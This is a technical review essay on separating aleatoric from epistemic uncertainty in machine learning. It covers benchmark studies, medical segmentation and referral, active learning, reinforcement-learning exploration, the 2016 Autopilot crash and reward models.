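A correlation between two estimates doesn't show whether either one is right. To test that, Wizgall and colleagues built data for which they could calculate the correct answers. They kept the inputs of 13 real data sets, drew a true function at random from a known family, and generated targets from it with noise they chose. Because they knew the family, they could use Bayes' rule to calculate the distribution of functions still plausible given a particular training sample, which they call the reference posterior.

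The study used three families of functions (Gaussian processes, regression trees and small neural networks), four patterns of noise, and two ways of covering the input range with training data. This made 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds. The study then compared the estimates from 17 methods with the known values.

The rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic estimates and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric ones. SNGP with a variance output and a variational latent Gaussian process did best on both. Evidential regression was one of the two worst methods.

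The two top-ranked methods both use Gaussian processes, and so did one of the three families of true functions. Methods ranked higher when the true function came from a family like their own, but the best and worst methods were the same for all three families. The scores measure only the order of the estimates, so a method could score well even if its variances were ten times too small. All the tasks were regression on tables of numbers, which is much easier than estimating depth from photographs.

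Knowing the true uncertainties also makes it possible to measure entanglement properly. Wizgall's team define excess entanglement as the correlation between a method's two estimates minus the correlation between the two true quantities. The result depends on the definition of true epistemic uncertainty. One definition is the spread of the plausible functions at an input. Another is the expected excess error, which is how much worse the network's prediction would do than the true function, averaged over the plausible functions.

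| Method | Correlation between its estimates | Excess, using the spread | Excess, using expected excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Variational latent Gaussian process | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Evidential regression | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| NGBoost-NIG (boosted trees) | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

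The true spread and the true noise had an average correlation of 0.42, so a deep ensemble's estimates were slightly less correlated than the true values, and dropout's were only slightly more correlated. Wizgall and colleagues therefore conclude that entanglement is less severe than Mucsányi's team reported, at least when the spread is the target.

Subtracting the inevitable 0.45 from the ImageNet correlations still leaves a much larger excess than most methods in the table have. Those methods also had lower raw correlations to begin with. The two benchmarks are hard to compare directly because the newer one used regression and variances, while the ImageNet one used classification and entropies. The newer results show that regression methods can avoid most of the excess, but they don't show that the ImageNet classifiers did.

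*Not Just How Much, But Where* credits de Jong and colleagues with a 2026 proof that valid estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty must correlate, so zero correlation would be the wrong goal. Low excess entanglement also doesn't make an estimate accurate. The deep ensemble had less excess entanglement than SNGP, but SNGP's estimates were closer to the truth.

Every method's epistemic estimates followed the spread more closely than they followed the expected excess error. This fits the argument in *Position* that disagreement between models does not measure the bias they share.

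Part of SNGP's success seems to come from spectral normalization, which stops the hidden layers from mapping very different inputs to the same features. A related method that puts a Gaussian process on learned features without this constraint had a correlation of 0.38 with the expected excess error, compared with 0.65 for SNGP. Because the two methods also differ in their output layers, Wizgall and colleagues tested spectral normalization separately by adding it to eight other neural methods. It raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features. Stronger weight penalties gave at most half that gain. Ensembles and dropout did not improve, because their estimates come from disagreement between models.

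### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task

In most earlier tests, researchers judged epistemic estimates by whether they were higher on out-of-distribution inputs. Wizgall and colleagues checked whether this is a fair substitute. They trained each method on chemical measurements of white wines, then used its epistemic estimate to tell red wines from white ones not used in training. The score is the probability that a random red wine gets a higher estimate than a random white one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

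Red wines as a group lie far from white wines in these measurements, so the researchers repeated the test with red and white wines equally far from the training data.

| Method | All wines | Wines at equal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Variational latent Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.937 | 0.528 |
| Evidential regression | 0.482 | 0.569 |
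| Distance from the training data alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On all wines, a simple distance measure did as well as any uncertainty method, and the methods ranked much as they had on the known uncertainties. Among wines at equal distance, the two rankings were almost unrelated. A classifier trained to tell these wines apart still scored 0.954, so there were differences to detect. But the two methods with the best epistemic estimates now scored barely above chance, and the ensembles scored highest.

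Detecting whether an input comes from a different source than the training data is not the same as estimating epistemic uncertainty, which concerns how wrong the prediction might be, given that data. For example, a model trained on white wines can have little epistemic uncertainty about a red wine if its measurements fall among those of many white wines and the same relation holds for both. The model may be much more uncertain about a white wine with a very unusual composition, even though that wine belongs to the training population.

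The test is some evidence against the two leading methods. By the reference calculation, the matched red wines had higher uncertainty than the matched white ones, but the two methods' estimates hardly differed between them. The methods were accurate within the range of white wines but failed to detect unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values.

This also weakens the case for the specialised pair on ImageNet. The evidence for the Mahalanobis method there is that it detects corrupted images, which doesn't establish that it measures the model's epistemic uncertainty about them.

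### Medical images

*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 pairings of an aleatoric method with an epistemic one. The networks outlined lung nodules in CT scans, tumours in MRI scans, and the optic disc and cup in photographs of the eye. At least four specialists had annotated each image, so the researchers could compare the aleatoric estimates with how much the specialists disagreed.

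They asked whether the estimate that should suit a task works best on it. Epistemic uncertainty should be better at detecting unfamiliar images, aleatoric uncertainty at predicting where annotators disagree, and total uncertainty at predicting errors. Their score compares the performance of the suitable estimate with that of the unsuitable one, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means they perform equally well. If epistemic uncertainty's performance at detecting unfamiliar images is 0.9 and aleatoric uncertainty's is 0.6, the score is 0.25.

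The suitable estimate did better for most models and tasks. Ensembles had the best results overall, both in performance and on this score. An ensemble of five ordinary segmentation networks, with no special output for ambiguity, had average performance ranks of 4.8, 1.6 and 2.5 out of 19 on the three data sets, compared with 10.5, 4.3 and 5.4 for the same network with dropout.

The separation was still incomplete. Among the models that were not ensembles, the choice of aleatoric method affected how well a model detected unfamiliar images, which should not happen if detection depends only on the epistemic part. The researchers also warn that their score does not measure dependence between the estimates, because the difficulty of the task can also affect the score.

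Christensen and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is epistemic collapse, in which the sampled models nearly all predict the same thing. In every combination with an epistemic method, the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the average aleatoric one, so the total was almost the same as the aleatoric part and added little information. They tried multiplying the epistemic estimates by a constant before adding them, but this did not help, since a constant can correct the overall scale but can't create disagreement between the models.

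### Training each estimate on its own target

If the aleatoric and epistemic estimates come from the same predicted probabilities, one remedy is to train them separately. This requires labels for ambiguity, which can come from data sets where several annotators label each example.

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) proposed CREDENCE in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. It first predicts human-readable concepts from a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then predicts the final label from those concepts. Several output heads predict each concept, and the variance between them is the epistemic estimate. Another head learns to predict how much annotators disagree, and its prediction is the aleatoric estimate.

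On a set of restaurant reviews, CREDENCE's aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.35 for a deep ensemble. Its epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.25 with errors, compared with 0.20 for the ensemble, but its accuracy was lower, at 68.2% against 71.1%. On a set of online comments with 28 emotion categories, its aleatoric correlation was only 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the ensemble. The comparison favours CREDENCE because its aleatoric head learned from annotators' disagreement, which the ensemble never used.

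*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) describes a second design that also trains the epistemic estimate on its own target. One head learns to predict the size of the model's error on each concept. Another learns to predict the entropy of the annotators' labels. For example, if three of five annotators choose "positive" and two choose "unknown", the target is 0.97 bits. The heads share no trainable weights and use different projections of the features, so training one does not change the other.

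The table compares this design with a deep ensemble on three of the five data sets. In the last one, the reference for ambiguity is based on how often possible answers occur in a body of text.

| Data set | Method | Correlation between estimates | Epistemic estimate with errors | Aleatoric estimate with ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Deep ensemble | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Restaurant reviews | Separate heads | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
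| Hate speech | Deep ensemble | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Hate speech | Separate heads | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Ambiguous questions | Deep ensemble | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ambiguous questions | Separate heads | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Across all five data sets, the correlation between the two uncertainty estimates was 0.05 to 0.08 with separate heads and 0.75 to 0.84 with standard methods. The correlation with separate heads was so low partly because the training loss penalized correlation between the heads. Without the penalty, the correlation on the restaurant reviews was 0.12 to 0.23 over 24 runs. This is a better measure of what separate training achieves, and it is still far below the ensemble's 0.79.

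The last two columns matter more because they show whether each estimate follows its own target. The aleatoric estimates improved a lot and the epistemic ones a little. Ambiguity also reduced the epistemic estimate's ability to detect errors less than it reduced the ensemble's. The estimate's error-detection score fell from 0.76 on the clearest of the ambiguous questions to 0.65 on the most ambiguous, while the ensemble's fell from 0.73 to 0.53.

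But the epistemic head's target also reflects ambiguity in the data. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a review positive and the model correctly predicts 0.6. If the recorded label is "positive", the model's error is 0.4, even though it has nothing left to learn. An epistemic head that fits its target perfectly will therefore output uncertainty for that review. The variance output in regression has a similar problem.

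The evidence that this estimate shrinks with more data is also weak. When the training set grew from a quarter of the data to all of it, a gradient associated with the epistemic head fell only slightly, from 0.687 to 0.646, and this gradient is not itself the uncertainty estimate.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the high correlations between the two estimates in standard methods to both being computed from the same predictive distribution. They cite a 2026 result by Tomov and colleagues that no calculation from that distribution alone can separate the two kinds. That result applies fully to a single classifier's probabilities, but an ensemble provides more information because its separate predictions show whether the members agree. Ensembles instead fail when the disagreement between members doesn't reflect what the data leave undetermined.

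### Is the concept at fault?

Poor results might mean that the methods estimate the two quantities badly, or that the quantities themselves are poorly defined. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found that the entropy split is incoherent in several ways and questioned whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to a total.

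With two classes, the total uncertainty can't exceed 1 bit, so an aleatoric estimate of 0.9 bits leaves at most 0.1 bits for epistemic uncertainty, however little relevant training data the model had. The mutual information also depends on where the models' probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If two models assign probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 to a class, the mutual information is 0.029 bits. If they assign 0.05 and 0.25, the difference is the same but the mutual information is 0.061 bits.

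Wimmer and colleagues proposed that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when only the average prediction changes. Mutual information does not meet this requirement. *Not Just How Much, But Where* defends this behavior because a measure that ignored the average would understate disagreement about rare classes. If the class is a serious disease, for example, a rise in its predicted probability from 5% to 25% matters a great deal. The paper also found that the quality of the sampled models affected its results at least as much as the choice of measure did, so a better measure alone would not solve the problem.

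In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers care about. In an earlier version, from 2024, they list associations they consider spurious. One is between a model's predictive uncertainty and the process that generates the data. In the flat fit to the sine wave, for example, the predicted variance came almost entirely from the network's failure to fit the curve. Another is between random variation in a model's parameters and uncertainty that data can reduce. In some very simple dropout networks, this variation stays the same however much data they train on.

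Their alternative starts from a decision and its loss. According to the summary in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), uncertainty is the smallest loss an agent can expect under its own beliefs, and the useful question is how far new data would lower it. Uncertainty about the same distance could then differ depending on whether the distance is used to decide if a car should brake or to survey a wall.

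Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* that popular definitions of the two kinds contradict each other. They would replace the two categories with a spectrum of uncertainties tied to practical tasks.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that two definitions of epistemic uncertainty can contradict each other. Suppose a hidden switch, equally likely to be on or off, fully determines an outcome, and nothing in the training data depends on the switch. The mutual information is 1 bit and the average entropy is 0, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic under the entropy split. But more training data would not reduce it, so anyone who defines epistemic uncertainty as the part that vanishes with more training data must call it aleatoric, even though observing the switch would remove it.

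The example shows that whether uncertainty is "reducible" depends on which data someone could collect, as was true of the blank walls and the lidar. I therefore see this as an objection to one common shorthand, not to the distinction itself.

Others defend the distinction, including a reply titled *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues argued in 2026 that the dichotomy is sound and that the problem is the current mathematical frameworks. *JUCAL* likewise stresses a point the rival views share, that someone who knew the exact probability of every outcome for a given input would have no epistemic uncertainty about that input.

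Data with known uncertainty show that this shared core is clear enough to test. It defines what it means to have no epistemic uncertainty but leaves open how to quantify partial ignorance, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

Alamri and colleagues argue that the measure of uncertainty follows from the choice of loss. They take the outcomes a model would generate, score the true distribution against them, and average over the plausible models. The result is always the sum of a bias, a variance and an entropy. With the logarithmic loss, the variance term is the mutual information and the entropy term is the average entropy. With squared error, they are the variance of the means and the average of the variances, as in Kendall and Gal's formula. On this view, the two formulas disagree because they come from different losses. The bias is the distance between the averaged model and the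 true distribution, and nobody can calculate it from the model alone.

### Three definitions applied to one model

The choice of definition matters most when a model underfits. Suppose three networks have learned nearly flat lines and predict distances of 9.9, 10 and 10.1 metres for every input. At one input, there is enough training data to tell that the true average is close to 13. Another input lies in a gap in the data. The true average there is 10, but judging from the data it could as easily be 6 or 14.

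| | Plenty of data | Gap in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Networks' predictions | 9.9, 10, 10.1 | 9.9, 10, 10.1 |
| True averages still plausible | 12.9, 13, 13.1 | 6, 10, 14 |
| Actual true average | 13 | 10 |
| Spread of the networks | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Excess error against the actual truth | 9 | 0 |
| Expected excess error over plausible truths | 9.007 | 10.67 |

If epistemic uncertainty is defined as the spread of plausible models, and the three networks stand for those models, then it is 0.007 at both inputs. Both figures are misleading, because the networks are 3 metres off at the first input and could be 4 metres off at the second. A correct Bayesian calculation would give a spread of 10.67 in the gap but still 0.007 at the first input, because the data there leave almost no doubt about the truth.

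Excess error relative to the truth detects the mistake at the first input, but it is zero in the gap, where the networks are right only by luck. Computing it also requires knowing the truth, so it scores predictions after the fact.

Wizgall and colleagues favour the remaining definition, which gives a high value at both inputs. Let μ̂ be the network's prediction and let μ_F and σ_F² be the mean and noise variance under one plausible function F. The expected squared error under that function is σ_F² + (μ_F − μ̂)². Averaging over all the plausible functions gives what they call the posterior risk:

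E[σ_F²] + Var(μ_F) + (E[μ_F] − μ̂)²

The first term is the aleatoric part, and the other two make up the epistemic part. Var(μ_F) is the spread of the plausible truths. The last term, called the deployment gap, is the squared distance between the network's prediction and the best prediction the data allow. At the first input, the spread is 0.007 and the gap is 9, while in the region without data they are 10.67 and 0. The epistemic totals are similar, but a better model would help at the first input, and more data would help in the region without any.

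It is debatable whether the deployment gap is uncertainty at all. Someone who analysed the same data correctly would have almost no doubt about the first distance, so the problem there is the network's error. Counting the gap as uncertainty makes sense for a user who has only the network's prediction and needs to know how far to trust it, but less sense for a scientist who wants to know which values are consistent with the data.

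Posterior risk also depends on which functions seemed plausible before anyone saw the data, so two people with different assumptions would assign different epistemic uncertainty to the same network and training set. This is not a problem in the synthetic tasks, because Wizgall and colleagues chose the family of functions themselves. Nobody knows the right family for a street photograph, so the researchers propose posterior risk as a standard for testing methods, not as something a network should output.

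## What should a deployed system do with each kind?

A deployed system uses uncertainty estimates to choose between actions, such as braking and driving on. If it must act without getting more information, only its total uncertainty matters. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is useful when the system can get more information, such as a training label, a second sensor reading or a person's opinion, because each of these reduces a different part of the total.

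As Bickford Smith and colleagues argue, how to measure total uncertainty depends on the decision and its loss. In the worked example of Kendall and Gal's formula, inputs A and B both have an average predicted distance of 10 metres. A has an epistemic variance of 0.67 and an aleatoric variance of 4, while B has 10.67 and 0.25. If a car must brake now for an object less than 6 metres away, and failing to brake then is 20 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, it should brake when the probability of a distance below 6 metres exceeds about 5%.

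If the total variances describe normal distributions, that probability is 3.2% for A and 11.3% for B, so the car should brake only for B. Swapping the aleatoric and epistemic parts of either input would not change the decision. But a car that used only the predicted variance would calculate 2.3% for A and almost zero for B, so it would not brake for either.

### What information is worth

A new training label is one more noisy observation of the outcome at an input. If both kinds of uncertainty are normal, with an epistemic variance of e and an aleatoric variance of a, one label reduces the epistemic variance by

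e²/(e + a)

The table compares this with two other ways of getting information. One is to ask an expert who knows the true relation but sees only the same input. The other is to measure the actual distance with a second sensor whose error variance is 0.01.

| Source of information | Reduction in variance at A | Reduction in variance at B |
|---|---|---|
| One more training label | 0.10 | 10.42 |
| Expert who sees the same input | 0.67 | 10.67 |
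| Second sensor | 4.66 | 10.91 |

A system that ranks inputs by predicted variance would request the label at A, where it helps less than a hundredth as much. A second sensor reading makes more sense at A, because it removes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty about that case.

Ranking by total variance would pick B here, but it can fail in other cases. An input with e = 1 and a = 15 has a larger total than B, yet one label there reduces the variance by only 0.06. Ranking by epistemic variance can also be wrong when labels are scarce. One label reduces the variance by 0.40 if e = 4 and a = 36, but by 1.90 if e = 2 and a = 0.1. With n labels the reduction is e²/(e + a/n), which approaches e as n grows, so ranking by epistemic variance is right when labels are plentiful.

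*Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) gives another reason for separating the two kinds, to make decisions robust to epistemic uncertainty. The distinction matters when one model makes many decisions. Suppose ten predictions share the same model error but have independent noise. For ten inputs like A, the average error has a variance of 0.67 + 0.40 = 1.07. For ten inputs like B, the variance is 10.69, almost as large as for a single input.

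*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the common advice to collect labels where epistemic uncertainty is high, and to look for additional features or a more flexible model where aleatoric uncertainty is high. A more flexible model cannot reduce real noise, so suggesting one makes sense only because an aleatoric estimate may include the model's own errors.

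### Referring a case to a person

A radiologist who rereads a scan can correct a model that has learned too little, but may also be unsure if the scan is ambiguous. A biopsy or a better scan could help in both situations. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of work on signals recorded from the body, describes a similar proposal in which a clinician reassesses the recording when epistemic uncertainty is high, and staff record the signal again or order a different test when aleatoric uncertainty is high. The review warns that current estimates do not separate the two kinds well enough for this, and recommends trying aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty on each task to see which works best.

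Most tests of referral count how many of the model's errors go to the reviewer, which in effect assumes that the reviewer is always right. Both kinds of uncertainty contribute to errors, so total uncertainty should do best in such tests. The results of two recent medical studies are mostly consistent with this.

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) trained five networks to tell benign from malignant nodules. The system refers an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much, as measured by mutual information, or if the average probability of malignancy is intermediate. Otherwise it recommends for or against a needle biopsy. In tests on 5,000 images, it referred 31% and advised against a biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 malignant nodules. But mutual information was worse at ranking the errors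 than the ensemble's confidence in its chosen class.

Sadib and colleagues then ran the system with the same thresholds on 614 images from another data set. The probability that a random malignant image scored higher than a random benign one fell from 94% to 79%, and the system referred 84% of the images. Referring so many is sensible when the system handles the images badly, but it leaves radiologists with most of the work. The high referral rate is not clear evidence for the epistemic estimate, because intermediate probabilities also trigger referrals.

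*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) describes a more worrying failure in deciding from retinal photographs which patients need specialist care. On one data set, referring the 73 of 366 cases with the highest total entropy left no missed patients among the rest. On a second, with a model trained for that data set, referring about a fifth of the cases still left 72 missed patients, down from 129, and mutual information worked less well than entropy.

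When the researchers ran the first model on the second data set, referral by entropy left 519 missed patients. Referral by the model's variance alone, which is closer to an epistemic estimate, left 478. The epistemic signal may have had a small advantage on unfamiliar images, but neither signal was useful. The researchers found that the ranking was weak, so changing the threshold would not have solved the problem.

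The best measure also depends on which errors matter most. *Not Just How Much, But Where* compares ten referral rules by their error rates across all levels of referral, so lower scores are better. For errors of any kind, entropy scored 0.127 and a measure of epistemic uncertainty about the critical classes scored 0.143. For missed critical cases, the epistemic measure scored best at 0.285, compared with 0.436 for ordinary mutual information. This fits Bickford Smith and colleagues' argument that the loss should determine the measure.

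Accuracy on the cases a model keeps can also make it look safer than it is. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, keeping only the quarter of gastrointestinal images with the most confident predictions raised accuracy from 68% to 85%. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images. The model still missed 39% of the abnormal images it kept, and the published figures imply that about 18% of the images it kept and classified as normal were abnormal. That error rate doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the method reliably identifies normal cases.

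### Choosing data to label

Choosing which inputs to label is the use that most clearly requires separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but the measured gains are modest. In Depeweg and colleagues' tests, mutual information did clearly better than total entropy only on the problem where the two measures had different shapes. In the study of atmospheric particles, choosing inputs with high disagreement and low predicted noise slightly improved the result with the researchers' own loss but worsened it with three of the other five.

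A shared error can explain why such a rule fails. Suppose the correct variances at an input are e = 9 and a = 0.25, so that one label would reduce the epistemic variance by 8.8. If the members of an ensemble all make nearly the same mistake, the ensemble's estimates might be 0.1 for the epistemic variance and 9.25 for the aleatoric variance. The formula then gives a reduction of only 0.001. A rule that avoids noisy inputs would avoid this one, although the model has more to learn there than almost anywhere else.

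Bickford Smith and colleagues also show that mutual information, which measures how much a label would reveal about the model's weights, can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty about predictions unlimited data would remove.

For normal distributions, the mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + e/a), so it depends only on the ratio of the two variances. It is 2.7 bits at B and 3.3 bits at an input with e = 0.01 and a = 0.0001. But a label at the second input can reduce the variance by at most 0.01, compared with 10.42 at B, so B is the better input to label for someone who cares about errors in metres.

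The usefulness of a label also depends on how often similar inputs will occur. Labeling an object that cars meet every day is more useful than labeling one they will meet once, even if the variances are equal.

### Exploration in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. When rewards are rare, researchers often give the agent a bonus for reaching situations that its model predicts badly. In a known failure called the noisy-TV problem, the agent stays in front of something unpredictable, such as a screen of random static, because its prediction errors there never disappear.

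Suppose the static has a noise variance of 4 and the agent's initial epistemic variance is also 4. After 100 observations, the epistemic variance falls to 0.04, but the expected squared error is still 4.04. An unexplored corridor has a noise variance of 0.01 and an epistemic variance of 1. If the bonus equals the squared error, the agent receives 4.04 on average from the static and 1.01 from the corridor, so it keeps watching the static. A bonus based on the predicted variance has the same effect. If the bonus equals the epistemic variance, the agent leaves for the corridor.

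This works only if the epistemic estimate falls as the agent sees more of the static. If the networks memorize different pieces of the noise, their predictions will continue to differ, and the agent may keep watching the static. If the networks all make the same wrong prediction about the corridor, the agent has no reason to explore it.

The Acrobot agents described earlier used predicted variance in the opposite way, to avoid simulated experience that might be wrong. High variance from any cause is a reason to distrust a prediction when planning, but only the part that more data could reduce is a reason to explore.

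### Would an uncertainty estimate have prevented the 2016 crash?

Kendall and Gal opened their paper with the fatal crash of May 2016. They argued that if the perception system had assigned high uncertainty to its mistake, the car might have made a better decision and would "likely avoid disaster". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated the crash.

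According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a truck turned left across a Florida highway, and a Tesla with Autopilot controlling its speed and steering hit the side of the trailer at 74 miles an hour. The weather was clear, the sun was behind the car, and the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The car recorded no collision warning, no automatic braking and no detection of any vehicle or object.

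Both agencies attribute this to the limits of the design. Emergency braking in cars of that generation was designed to avoid rear-end collisions. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the camera system classified targets using a large set of images of the rears of vehicles, so the side of a trailer would not be a "true" target. The radar looked for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, and the car braked automatically only if camera and radar agreed. This explanation does not depend on Kendall and Gal's account, in which the system confused the white trailer with bright sky.

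An uncertainty estimate could have helped only if the system produced one for the part of the image that contained the trailer. A depth network produces an estimate for every pixel, but a detector that reports only the vehicles it recognises would produce none for a trailer it missed. The estimate would also have had to be high, and a predicted variance could have been high or low for a target outside the training data. An epistemic estimate would have been a better choice, but at the speed Kendall and Gal reported, 50 dropout passes over one image would have taken 7.5 of the 10.4 seconds.

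The car would then have needed to act on the estimate. NHTSA notes that developers design these systems to avoid braking for false targets. If an uncertainty alarm goes off falsely in one frame out of a thousand, a camera that takes 30 frames a second will produce a false alarm about every 33 seconds on average. Braking hard each time on a highway would be dangerous.

A warning to the driver is less disruptive, and there may have been time for one. At 74 miles an hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 80 metres to stop, plus 50 metres if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The sight distance was 345 metres, though the trailer was in the car's lane for only part of the approach. But drivers would soon ignore a warning that came every 33 seconds.

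The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. The automation's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. An uncertainty estimate would not have changed this if nobody saw it.

An NHTSA-sponsored research project had also reported the missing capability in 2011, finding that emergency braking did not respond reliably to crossing traffic. When engineers already know that a system can't handle a type of situation, they can restrict where drivers use it without needing a network to estimate its uncertainty there. Autopilot did not restrict use by road type. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes another fatal collision between a partially automated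 Tesla and a semitrailer, at a Florida intersection in March 2019.

A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty, linked to a warning with few false alarms, might have helped in the 2016 crash. The official findings do not support the stronger claim that a high uncertainty estimate would probably have prevented it.

### Language models and reward models

*JUCAL* describes a way to adjust the two kinds of uncertainty separately in ensembles of classifiers, and tests it on language models fine-tuned to classify text. The method has two constants. One makes each member's probabilities more or less extreme, which mainly changes the aleatoric part. The other increases or reduces the differences between the members' logits without changing the average logits.

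Suppose two ensemble members give a class log-odds of 1 and 3. Their average probability is 0.84. Doubling their distance from the mean changes the log-odds to 0 and 4 and lowers the average probability to 0.74. If both members had given log-odds of 2, the same change would leave the probability at 0.88. The usual correction, a single temperature for the whole ensemble, would lower the confidence whether or not the members disagreed.

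In the best cases, the method reduced the negative log-likelihood by 15% compared with existing calibration methods, and reduced the number of labels needed to include the correct one at a given rate by 20%. An ensemble of five models could do better than temperature-calibrated ensembles of up to 50. The method chooses its constants by the likelihood of the combined prediction, so the results show that treating the two parts differently improves that prediction, but not that either part is correct. Calibration data similar to the training data also can't establish how much the ensemble members should disagree about unfamiliar texts.

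The split could also help determine how a language model should respond. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, a model might give equal probabilities to Tbilisi and Atlanta. It may have learned both facts and need only clarification of whether the user means the country or the US state. If it gives equal probabilities to two birth years for an obscure painter, asking the user is unlikely to help, but searching a reference work might.

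A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers use its scores to train language models. A variance output, if the model has one, can learn to predict how much raters disagree. But selecting high-scoring answers creates a different risk, because it favours answers that the model overrates. If 100 answers are equally good and their scores have independent, normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 2.5 too high on average.

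Subtracting the predicted standard deviation from each score may not help. Suppose a familiar but controversial answer has a score of 5, a rater variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 0.1. A strange answer has a score of 5.5, a rater variance of 0.25 and an epistemic variance of 4. Subtracting the raters' standard deviation gives scores of 3 and 5, so the strange answer ranks higher. Subtracting the epistemic standard deviation gives 4.7 and 3.5, so the familiar answer ranks higher. A developer who wants a high average rating should worry more about epistemic variance. Rater variance matters to a developer who wants to avoid answers that some people strongly dislike.

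### Checks before relying on a predicted variance

*Position* argues that epistemic estimates are suitable for high-stakes decisions only if developers acknowledge the estimates' limitations and users fully understand them. Developers can find some of these limitations before deployment.

Repeated labels for the same input can show whether a network's predicted variance comes from label noise. Half the squared difference between two independent labels equals the noise variance on average. If the noise is normal with constant variance, an estimate from 200 such pairs has a standard error of 10%. If the labels give a variance of 0.01 and the network predicts 1.01, label noise cannot account for the difference.

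The model may not be the cause of that difference. In the example of identical-looking walls at 2 and 4 metres, measuring one wall twice captures only the measurement error of 0.01. The other 1.00 comes from variation between walls, and to capture that, the developer would have to measure different walls that look the same. Repeated labels also can't reveal an error they share, such as one from a badly calibrated instrument.

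A few annotators give only a coarse reference for predicted variance. If four specialists mark a pixel as tumour or not, the variance of their votes can only be 0, 0.19 or 0.25. Christensen and colleagues compared predicted uncertainty with the annotators' variance using a correlation, which tests whether the two are high in the same places but not whether they are the same size.

A developer can also train a larger model, or use more data, and see whether the predicted variance falls. If the squared error on held-out data falls with it, some of the original variance was model error. If only the predicted variance falls, the network is probably overfitting. If neither changes, the variance may come from noise, a missing input or a loss that keeps both networks stuck. The comparison with squared error described earlier can help detect a stuck network.

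Extrapolating the trend to unlimited data is risky because the result depends on how fast the variance is assumed to fall. Suppose the variance drops from 1.0 to 0.6 when the data set grows fourfold. If the part that more data can remove shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data, the remaining noise variance is 0.47. If it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that amount, the remaining noise variance is 0.20.

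In this test, a falling epistemic estimate is not evidence that the model has learned what it was missing. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites findings that the estimate can fall as models grow, even when gaps in the training data remain, which is called epistemic collapse.

To test a model on unfamiliar inputs, developers can leave a whole hospital, season or type of camera out of training. Christensen and colleagues, for example, trained on eye photographs from one device and tested on photographs from two others. Developers can then check whether the estimated variance rises as much as the squared error. If the variance doubles while the squared error grows tenfold, the estimate responds to the change but seriously understates its effect.

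An uncertainty estimate may also rise for reasons other than unfamiliar input. Christensen and colleagues point out that larger segmented areas tend to have higher average uncertainty, so a detector could label every large lung nodule as unfamiliar and every small one as familiar. They adjusted their scores for the length of the outlines to reduce this effect. Even a careful test covers only the changes that someone thought to include, so good results with a new camera are little evidence of how the system will handle a new disease.

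The simplest check is to sort held-out cases by predicted variance, divide them into groups, and compare each group's average squared error with its average predicted variance. This tests whether the variances are the right size as well as whether they rank the cases correctly. It can't separate noise from model error, and a group average can hide large differences in how the model handles individual cases.

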